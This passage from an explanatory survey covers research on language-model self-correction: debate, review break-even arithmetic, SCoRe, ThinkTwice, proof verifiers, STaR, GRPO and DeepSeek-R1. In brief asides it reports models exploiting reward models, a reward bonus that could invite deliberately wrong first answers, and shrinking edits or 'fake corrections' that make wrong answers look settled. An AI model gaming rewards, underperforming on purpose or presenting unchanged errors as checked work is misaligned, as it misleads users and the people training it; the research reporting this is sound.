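The other criticism concerned multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues ran debates among three copies of GPT-3.5 on the whole GSM8K test set and compared them with majority votes over the same number of answers.

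| Answers generated per question | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate improved on a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time. But taking the most common of several independent answers helped more, and a second round of debate added nothing. The researchers regard debate as another way of reaching agreement among samples, in which the models choose the answer themselves instead of leaving it to a count. These figures cover one model on one kind of problem and do not rule out gains from debates between different models.

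### When does review pay?

Whether review raises a score depends on how many right answers it breaks and how many wrong ones it fixes. Suppose a model's first answers have accuracy *A*. Review breaks a share *c* of the right answers and fixes a share *w* of the wrong ones. The right answers that survive make up *A*(1 − *c*) of the total, and the repaired ones add (1 − *A*)*w*, so the new accuracy is

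A′ = A(1 − c) + (1 − A)w.

This is higher than *A* only if (1 − *A*)*w* is greater than *Ac*, or

w / c > A / (1 − A).

The right-hand side is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and it grows quickly as a model improves.

| First-answer accuracy | Wrong answers that review must fix if it breaks 1% of the right ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95.5% | 21% |
| 97% | 32% |
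| 99% | 99% |

GPT-4 started with 95.5% accuracy on GSM8K, so review would lower its score if it changed more than 4.7% of the right answers to wrong ones, even if it corrected every wrong answer. After two rounds of review, accuracy fell to 89.0%, which means at least 6.8% of the right answers became wrong, and more if review corrected any wrong ones.

A critic that improves a weak model's answers can make a strong model's answers worse. If review corrects 10% of wrong answers and makes 1% of right answers wrong, a model with 80% accuracy rises to 81.2%, while a model with 95% accuracy falls to 94.6%.

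*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends this to many rounds. If the two rates are the same in every round, the accuracy after round *t* is

A_t = (1 − c − w)A_{t−1} + w.

Accuracy stops changing when *A* = *w* / (*w* + *c*). With the rates in the last example, that is 10/11, or about 91%. Repeated review would slowly raise the weaker model's accuracy to 91% and lower the stronger model's to the same level. In practice the rates are unlikely to stay constant, because the errors that remain after several rounds tend to be the hard ones.

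A strong model's errors may also be harder to fix from the start. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models and found that the strongest, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, fixed only 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. At DeepSeek's accuracy and repair rate, review lowers the score if it changes more than about 1.1% of right answers to wrong ones. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the study compared only three models and DeepSeek made few errors. If the pattern holds, better models fix a smaller share of their errors, even though they need to fix a larger share for review to raise their scores.

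The same experiment suggests that a model may not need to find an error before fixing it. The Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, so some of its corrections may have been luckier second attempts. When the prompt included the model's own hint about where the error was, the share of errors fixed fell from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude and from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5. The hints may have pointed to the wrong place or led the model to repeat its faulty reasoning.

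### Which tasks suit review?

According to Kamoi and colleagues, an experiment can show that a model corrects itself only if the model starts from the best first answer that the available resources allow, then reviews that answer without extra information. If the model can search the web during review, for example, it should also have been able to search before writing its draft. Running code is a special case, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program. To show that review is worth the computation, researchers also have to compare it with other uses of the same amount of computation, such as a majority vote.

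By these standards, no major study up to May 2024 had shown reliable gains on general tasks from prompting a model to review its own work. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is producing reliable feedback, and that models can usually revise well once they have it. But in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues in the previous section, models often failed to apply nearly ideal feedback, which suggests that the second conclusion has limits.

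They report that correction works when a task provides reliable external feedback, or when the model has been fine-tuned on many examples of feedback, a case the next section covers. They also report that prompting alone can work when an answer is much easier to check than to produce.

Answers that split into parts can be easier to check than to produce, which is why Chain-of-Verification could improve lists. The same is true of some puzzles, such as the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, finding (7 − 8/8) × 4 may take many attempts, but checking it takes three small calculations. Many other tasks are harder to check. To check a long argument, a model may need the same understanding that it lacked when it made the mistake.

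Explicit constraints, such as a list of required words, are also easy to check. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which review remained somewhat useful for such constraints, but not for open-ended reasoning. However, the CommonGen-Hard result shows that a model can still check them badly. GPT-3.5's review made coverage worse, although a short program could have found every missing word, so it is better to use a program where one can be written.

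Style and safety differ from reasoning because a model may be able to recognise a poor answer even after writing one. Huang and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to reasoning and accept that review may help with style and safety, noting that models can judge whether a response is inappropriate more reliably than whether an argument contains a mistake. The objection about weak first prompts still applies if only the review prompt asks for a polite or harmless answer.

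Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. The revised texts moved towards the reviewing model's usual way of writing, without necessarily correcting the draft's errors. This could help an editor who wants smoother prose, but the smoothness is not evidence that the translation is accurate.

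Kamoi and colleagues also qualify the negative results, noting that most experiments on unaided review used simple critique prompts and that written criteria or smaller questions might produce better feedback. Some newer prompts are at least more neutral. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the critic is told not to assume the answer is right or wrong, and can reply "No errors found."

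### Newer methods and models

In 2025, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reached a more favourable conclusion using CorrectBench, a benchmark that covers mathematics, everyday and scientific knowledge, and programming. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The table shows the average change in percentage points for the methods without external tools. For comparison, the first row shows the result of a prompt that only asks the model to reason step by step.

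| Method | GSM8K | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning without review | +5.50 | −2.53 | −1.93 | −2.04 |
| RCI (find problems, then improve) | +0.54 | −0.20 | −3.67 | +1.42 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +5.77 | +4.18 | −1.42 | +18.85 |
| Self-Refine | +5.28 | +6.65 | +1.10 | +22.13 |
| Reflexion without tools | −18.82 | −10.11 | −16.07 | +0.69 |

The large gains on GPQA start from an average score of only 18.56%, below the 25% that random guessing would score on the benchmark's usual four-option questions. A baseline this low suggests a problem with the first prompt or the answer format. The paper also gives the gain for Chain-of-Verification as 23.24 points in the text but 18.85 in the results table.

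The methods also differ from their baselines in more than the review step. In the published prompts, Self-Refine uses nine worked examples for its first draft and solves problems by writing programs, while its baseline has no examples. Chain-of-Verification asks for a direct and concise first answer, so the model can first reason at length only in the later steps. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning improved results about as much as either method.

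RCI, one of the methods Huang and colleagues examined in 2023, is the closest to simply asking the model to review its answer. Its small and mixed effects fit the 2023 result much better than the gains from Self-Refine do. CorrectBench therefore shows that some multi-step procedures beat a simple prompt, but not that they do so because the model reviews its own errors.

The benchmark also includes the two rates needed for the break-even formula. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Chain-of-Verification, it fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. At those rates, review raises accuracy only if less than about 84% of a model's first answers are correct. Checking answers using web searches, as RARR does, improved both rates, to 47.1% and 4.5%, which raises the limit to about 91%.

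The estimated gain from review is much larger on GPQA than on HotpotQA. Claude's first-answer accuracy was 32.3% on GPQA and 88.3% on HotpotQA. With each dataset's repair and error rates, the formula gives an accuracy after review of 51.1% on GPQA and 88.5% on HotpotQA. These figures are only illustrative, because the answers under review seem to have come from several models.

DeepSeek-V3 gained little from review on most of the datasets. Before review, it already had the highest or second-highest score on all seven, including 95.1% on GSM8K. Its training also drew on a model that checks its work while reasoning, so a separate review may have repeated checks DeepSeek-V3 had already made.

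Review may still help models that already reason at length. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested an extra round of review on such models. Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy rose from 74.00% to 78.32% on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations, so review must have fixed at least 16.6% of its wrong answers. The paper does not present the gain as statistically established, and a starting accuracy of 74% leaves much more room for improvement than 95% does.

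### Help from the answer key

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested an unusually easy version of self-correction. Eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, answered questions in mathematics and logic. After each wrong answer, the model saw the correct answer next to its own reasoning and wrote itself a hint for solving the problem. A filter removed the correct answer from any hint that contained it. The model then tried the question again with only the hint.

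Accuracy rose by just 4.4% on average. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so they could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself. Models trained to reason at length gained no more than ordinary ones.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot explain its error when shown the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. This is a reasonable conclusion about models of this size, but the task also required writing a useful hint that leaves out the answer, which ordinary review does not. A model might understand its mistake and still fail to write such a hint.

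Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Many long hints repeated themselves, included irrelevant statements or continued the problem with invented text. Because hard problems might produce both long hints and wrong answers, the researchers compared 100 examples of similar difficulty by hand. The longer hints were still mostly unhelpful.

### Ten rounds of review

If one round of review does not help, more rounds may not either. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash to improve their previous answers ten times in a row. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflective writing. In half of them, the model received one external check at the third round, such as a calculation or a fact-check.

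Without the check, the models changed less and less of their text. The average edit distance, which measures how much two texts differ, fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, ranging from 37% for Gemini to 84% for Claude. On arithmetic and programming tasks, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly.

Wrong answers often persisted as the edits became smaller. A model ought to stop changing a correct answer, so a user who saw the edits shrink could easily assume that the model had found the right one.

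After the external check, the text changed 28% more than it had in the previous round. DeVilling takes this as evidence that a small amount of outside information can break the cycle, but a bigger change is not necessarily an improvement. The experiment also does not establish the "structural limit on self-correction" that DeVilling proposes, because it tested only three inexpensive models with one basic review prompt.

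### What is known about current models

None of these experiments measures how review changes the accuracy of the strongest models of late 2026. The formula suggests that review can add little accuracy on easy questions. At the 96% to 98% accuracy of the best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, review that made 1% of the right answers wrong would have to correct 24% to 49% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same. On problems that these models often get wrong, it would have to correct a much smaller share, so review could be worthwhile if the model can recognise its errors.

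*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), a case study, provides some indirect evidence on whether models can correct their own answers by reviewing them. It compares six frontier models' explanations of their own errors with each model's accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. The explanations did not always match the model's performance in those sessions, so a plausible account of a mistake is weak evidence that the model will avoid it next time.

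## Can a model be trained to check its own work?

Training can improve a model's ability to check its own work, whereas a prompt that asks for a review can only use the ability the model already has. During training, the model revises thousands of answers, a program compares the revisions with the correct answers, and the weights are adjusted based on the results. Afterwards, the model can review new answers without external feedback.

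Chen and colleagues found that papers on unaided self-correction had become rare by mid-2026, and that almost every new system for revising answers relied on an external check. Training moves the external check earlier, so what we can conclude about unaided improvement from a trained model depends on the outside information used to train it.

### SCoRe

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with a model whose accuracy fell when it reviewed its own answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark on its first attempt, but only 41.4% when prompted to look for a possible error and answer again.

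The researchers first tried fine-tuning the model on examples of successful correction. One set, based on the STaR method, contained the model's own exchanges in which it corrected a wrong first answer. The other, Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with correct answers to the same problem. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

| Method | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
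|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, plus examples of right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples of right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning failed for two reasons. First, the training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed the model's first answers and therefore its mistakes. The model got better at correcting the old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. Second, the fine-tuned models made too few changes to their answers, and often made none.

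Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model trains on its current answers. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, the model soon stopped changing its first answers. On the training problems, a model can get as much reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it as by finding and fixing errors.

SCoRe makes this strategy less profitable in two stages. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't do well by perfecting its first answer, so it has to learn to improve on it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

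bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 10, the second answer scores 11 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong and −10 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

A bonus like this could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose, so that it has something to correct. The results show no sign of this, since first answers improved by 7.4 points.

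The paper's headline figure, a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, is the difference between the original model's loss of 11.2 points on review and the trained model's gain of 4.4. The table shows that most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. SCoRe also corrected a larger share of wrong answers, 14.5% compared with about 10% before training. At SCoRe's rates, the break-even formula from the previous section implies that review helps when fewer than about 86% of first answers are right.

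The result for programming is clearer because training did not improve the model's first answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on one set of programming problems and tested on another, HumanEval. Its score rose from 52.4% to 64.6% when it reviewed its answers. Without the training, its score rose from 53.7% to 56.7%.

On MATH, SCoRe also improved accuracy more than a majority vote with the same number of answers. Voting among 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and correcting each once before the vote raised it by 10.5.

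SCoRe used reference answers for mathematics and test suites for programs during training, but the trained model can review its answers without them. This is good evidence that a model can learn to check its own work unaided, although learning the skill still depended on outside help.

### ThinkTwice

*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler reward. The model first writes eight solutions to each problem, and training rewards those that reach the reference answer. The program then picks one of the eight at random, right or wrong, and prompts the model to review it. The model writes eight revisions, which are rewarded in the same way. The review prompt doesn't reveal whether the first solution was right, and the model gets no bonus for changing it.

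The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on AIME and on average across five mathematics benchmarks. The scores are pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training | AIME, first answers | AIME, after review | Average, first answers | Average, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 45.3% | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| Solving only | 39.1% | 48.9% | 62.2% | 67.4% |
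| ThinkTwice | 44.1% | 60.4% | 65.6% | 71.9% |

ThinkTwice had the best scores both before and after review. But review added about 16 points on AIME for both ThinkTwice and the untrained model, and on average it added more for the untrained model. The untrained model had more errors to fix, so an equal gain is harder to achieve after training. Still, judging by final scores alone would overstate how much training improved review.

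Some of the gain may also come from the extra room the review gives the model to write. The experiment limited each solution to 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and in one of the published examples the first solution never reached a final answer. The review completed the calculation, which is useful but different from finding an error.

Two other results are better evidence that the model learned to check. When several models reviewed the same first solutions, ThinkTwice's revisions scored highest no matter which model had written the solutions. In the second half of training, it also changed almost no right answers to wrong ones when reviewing solutions to the training problems.

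As with SCoRe, training required reference answers, here for 7,500 problems, but the finished model works without them. The second phase added only 3% to the training time over the same number of steps.

### Does the model know when to change its mind?

A model that rarely changes its answers will abandon few correct ones, but it may also reject valid corrections. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) tested for both effects. A model answered 327 questions, read an argument against each answer and then gave a final answer. The arguments came from 17 sources, including much stronger models and the model itself.

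Untrained models mostly gave in to arguments against their answers. Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time when it was initially right and the argument was wrong, and 84.1% of the time when it was initially wrong and the argument was right. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%.

Abbasloo and Cheng then trained both models with their own version of SCoRe. The models gave better first answers but were no better at deciding whom to believe. Apart from the effect of better first answers, the training changed final accuracy by −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma. This suggests that SCoRe teaches a fairly narrow skill, though it doesn't contradict the 2024 results, which involved different models and no opposing argument.

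Another method directly trains the model to decide whether to keep or change its answer. The model answers, writes the strongest argument it can against its answer, judges whether that argument is correct, and answers again. A program checks both answers and the judgement against the reference answer. After this training, Qwen kept 88.9% of its right answers when the argument was wrong, but accepted only 53.3% of valid corrections. Its final accuracy still rose by 12.3 points, because keeping the original answer was more often the right choice.

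Even after training, the Qwen model gained little from arguing against its own answers. Across nine public benchmarks, it averaged 55.6% before its counterargument and 55.9% after it, whereas the original model had fallen from 53.3% to 50.0%. Training therefore removed most of the harm from self-criticism but did little to make it improve answers. The method needs reference answers during training but not when the model is in use.

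### Reflection inside one long answer

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out a long chain of reasoning before they give a final answer. They often backtrack, with phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". Many learned to do this through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and others by imitating models trained that way. This checking uses no outside feedback when the model is in use, but it comes from training with outside labels.

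Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 long responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another model marked each possible final answer within a response, and the researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

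These figures slightly understate the benefit of reflection. When most first answers are right, most reflections have nothing to correct. A model that starts at 80% and gains three percentage points has removed 15% of its errors, about the same share as SCoRe did. The method also misses any error the model corrects before its first candidate answer, because that correction counts as part of the first try.

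Training seems to improve the first try much more than the reflection. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from reflection grew by 0.3 and 0.1 points. They also fine-tuned models on long answers, varying the share that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. More corrections in the training data did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

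*FoE* (2026) describes how reflection weakens over a long answer. Within answers by one Qwen model, reflection was 62.5% less frequent in the last solution than in the first. "Fake correction", where the model edits the wording but continues with the same faulty logic, became more common.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy partway through an answer, in over a million answers from mostly small models. Such changes occurred in about 6% of answers and usually went with lower accuracy. On mathematics, their smallest model was right in 14.4% of answers with a change and 32.7% of those without. Hard problems explain part of this gap, which shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared answers to the same problem. An attempt that is already going badly may also be more likely to prompt a change, so the change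 itself need not be harmful.

The same model then had to reconsider every answer, and its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The published counts imply that it corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right ones to wrong ones. The score rose because there were twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, reconsidering would lower the score of any model that starts above about 51%.

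Models can sometimes find errors. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights read chains of arithmetic and algebra, each with one planted mistake, and sometimes identified exactly the first wrong step. However, a model may find a planted mistake more easily than one of its own, as the "blind spot" finding in the first section suggests.

### Learning to check proofs

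For most of these systems, a program could compare a final answer with a reference. That doesn't work for a proof, where the reasoning has to be right. Formal proof checkers, which the next section covers, require proofs to be written in a special language. Another approach is to train a model to check proofs written in ordinary language.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, does this in several steps:

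1. Mathematicians grade proofs written by a model as correct, nearly correct or fundamentally flawed. A verifier model learns to list the problems in a proof and to give the same grade as the mathematicians.
2. A verifier can give the right grade for an invented reason. A second model, the meta-verifier, therefore learns from human ratings of the verifier's criticisms. It checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade, and its score becomes part of the verifier's reward.
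3. A generator model writes a proof along with an assessment of it. The verifier's grade provides most of the reward, and the rest depends on whether the assessment is accurate. If the proof is flawed, the generator earns more by admitting the flaw than by denying it.
4. As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to grade. The system then runs many checks on each new proof and uses the combined result to train the verifier further, which reduces the need for human grades.

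When solving a problem, the generator can assess and revise its proof until it finds no more faults. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard university competition, by generating many candidate proofs and checking each one many times. It needed no human grades at this stage, but its standard for a good proof came from people. The result is strong evidence that models can learn to check proofs, but weaker evidence that they could learn this without people.

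Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, replaced the human ratings with reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in an attempt may find it when it can compare the attempt with a correct solution. In their method, one copy of a model gets the problem, the attempt and the reference solution. A second copy, the verifier, gets only the problem and the attempt, and learns to produce the feedback that the first copy would give. The verifier is also rewarded for correctly accepting or rejecting the attempt. After training, it works without the reference solution.

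The researchers tested this on problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time. The model wrote a solution, the verifier accepted it or explained what was wrong, and the model revised rejected solutions for up to 20 rounds. It solved 20.6% of the hard mathematics problems with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On science questions it had never solved in the initial trials, it solved 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. The trained system also beat Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, but the larger model had only one attempt and no revisions.

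Training improved the verifier's explanations as well as its verdicts. When the researchers supplied correct verdicts in every condition, feedback from the untrained verifier raised scores on the hard mathematics problems by 5.2 points compared with a fixed message that the solution seemed wrong. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points. Revising solutions also worked better than generating the same number of new ones and letting the verifier choose, except with a generator that had been trained only to solve problems in one attempt.

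Wu and Raghunathan also tried a version of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, but it had little effect. They used GPT-5.2 in place of the original, which they did not have, so the result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own system.

The verifier can also help train the generator. Standard reinforcement learning had stopped improving the generator, so the researchers trained it further inside the revision loop and rewarded correct final answers. Its first-attempt accuracy on the hard mathematics problems, measured without the verifier, then rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. When the generator gave itself feedback instead, without any reference solutions, first-attempt accuracy across both levels of difficulty rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% reached with the trained verifier. Of these experiments, this came closest to unaided improvement, but the reward still depended on known final answers.

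Google DeepMind's Aletheia, from February 2026, applies a similar loop to research mathematics. A version of the Gemini model writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it, and then revises it or starts again. It can also search the literature, so some of its information comes from outside the model. Google has not published which labels it used to train the underlying model to check proofs. The loop runs without a reference solution, but people still have to decide which results to trust.

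In a trial on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Aletheia's own check narrowed its answers to about 200 that mathematicians could grade. They found that 137 were fundamentally flawed, and only 13 correctly answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask. The check left people with far fewer answers to read, but an answer that passed it was still more likely to be wrong than right.

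### Checking without any labels

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with varying targets. They used no reference answers and based the reward on the model's own judgment of its solutions. This worked better than an entropy reward, which encourages the model to be certain, and performance kept improving without the collapse they saw with confidence-based rewards.

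By the definition used here, this reward is internal feedback, because a model judges the solutions and can be wrong. This is therefore the only experiment in this section in which a model learned from its own checking without outside labels. The paper classes the reward as external because solutions to the task are easier to check than to find.

Countdown is an unusually favourable case for self-checking because, as in the Game of 24, checking an answer takes only a few sums. A short program could do it instead of the model. He et al. call their evidence preliminary. On harder problems, the untrained verifiers in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments gave successive revisions higher and higher scores while accuracy stayed flat. A generator trained on such scores could learn to write convincing mistakes.

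## How do models learn from answers that can be checked automatically?

When a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, a model can produce its own training data. The model attempts many problems, the program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. People still supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but nobody has to write out solutions.

### STaR

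Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, tried this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Their loop has four steps:

1. A prompt with about ten worked examples leads the model to write out its reasoning and an answer for each training problem.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and discards the attempt if they differ.
3. Fine-tuning trains the original model on the attempts that remain.
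4. The new model attempts the problems again, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

The loop stalls on problems that the model never solves, because they add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to it. For example, they told the model that "grocery cart" was the correct answer to a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. They left this hint out of the training example, as if the model had found the answer alone.

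On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. Before training, it solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums. After 16 rounds of training, it reached 89.5% on sums of numbers with up to five digits, while a version trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning steps reached 76.3%.

Checking a model's answers against known ones provides external feedback on the answers but not on the reasoning. On a question with five options, a guess is right one time in five, and the faulty reasoning behind a correct guess enters the training data. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) measured the effect of filtering out such reasoning. A model was trained for five rounds on its own solutions to school mathematics problems, then tested on MATH-500, which is harder.

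| Solutions kept for training | Before training | Best round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.5% | 46.8% | 41.4% |
| Those with the right answer | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Those with the right answer and reasoning that passed automatic checks | 45.5% | 51.2% | 51.2% |

In the first round, the checks on arithmetic, logic and constraints rejected about 34% of the solutions that had the right answer. Some of the rejected reasoning may have been sound, but this stricter filter was the only one of the three that kept improving the model.

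Failed attempts can also become useful data without a hint. In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to repair an agent's failed attempts using feedback from the environment, and added the successful repairs to the training data. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, ordinary self-training raised the agent's success rate from 8.9% to 37.3%, and the repairs raised it by another 14.1 points. On HotpotQA, the repairs added only two points.

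### Group-relative policy optimisation

STaR throws wrong answers away. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also learn from them, by making them less likely. A common algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

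A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Each correct answer would have a larger advantage if fewer of the eight were correct.

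| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. STaR stalled for the same reason. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. Absolute Zero, which a later section covers, has the model write its own problems.

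Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some drop the division because it gives more weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. Without it, a rare success on a hard question counts for less. If a group's weight is the sum of the sizes of its eight advantages, a group with one correct answer has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group with the division, but only 44% without it.

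GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model by clipping the change in an answer's probability and penalising drift from a reference copy of the model. The algorithm works with any reward, including one from a majority vote (discussed in the section on label-free training).

### DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied this training at a large scale. They used GRPO directly on DeepSeek-V3 Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers in mathematics and code that passed its tests, and it also rewarded following a fixed output format. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

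The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, and to 86.7% with a majority vote. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero did worse on tasks that a program could not check. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and it scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. To produce DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added readable training examples and reward models that score helpfulness and safety. The AlpacaEval score rose to 87.6%, while the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose only to 79.8%.

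Guo and colleagues did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen language models learn to exploit them in long training runs. Even for general tasks, they used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

By 2026, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had become a standard way to train reasoning models, but its use was uneven. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of the 45 recent self-improving systems it counted relied on a target that a machine can check.

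Tan and colleagues also looked for improvement loops in 22 fields and found 55. All but two relied on tests, exact answers, simulations or the reproduction of a published result. Eight fields had no loop. Models answer exam questions in history and philosophy fairly well, but the real work of those fields can't be checked automatically. The number of loops in a field correlated more closely with how easily its work could be checked than with how much the models knew about it. However, the researchers graded ease of checking themselves, and their census could include only published systems.

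### Feedback that explains the failure

A model that receives a reward of 0 can learn that its attempt failed, but not why. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used other feedback from the environment. The model attempts a task, then receives a reward and a description of what happened. If the reward is low, the model writes a reflection on how to improve and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on both attempts and the reflection, which gets the same reward as the second attempt.

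A final step trains the model to do without the reflection. It minimises

L = −E[1(r₂ > 0) log π(y₂ | x)],

where x is the task, y₂ the second attempt, r₂ its reward, and π the probability that the model assigns. The bracket is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, so the model learns to produce successful second attempts from the task alone. Reflexion, in contrast, keeps its lessons in notes.

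The researchers compared this method with ordinary RLVR, using GRPO and roughly equal amounts of computation for both. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Qwen3-4B's final score was 0.87 with the method and 0.06 with ordinary RLVR, while Olmo-3-7B's was 0.20 and 0.04. The method's gains over RLVR were up to 27 points in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, and up to 11 points on HotpotQA.

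The GRPO example suggests why Sokoban gained most. When nearly every attempt fails, most groups contain no success, and a better-informed second attempt can supply one. The games also suited reflection because the researchers withheld the rules, so the model had to work them out from its failures. Reflection may help less where the prompt can state the rules.

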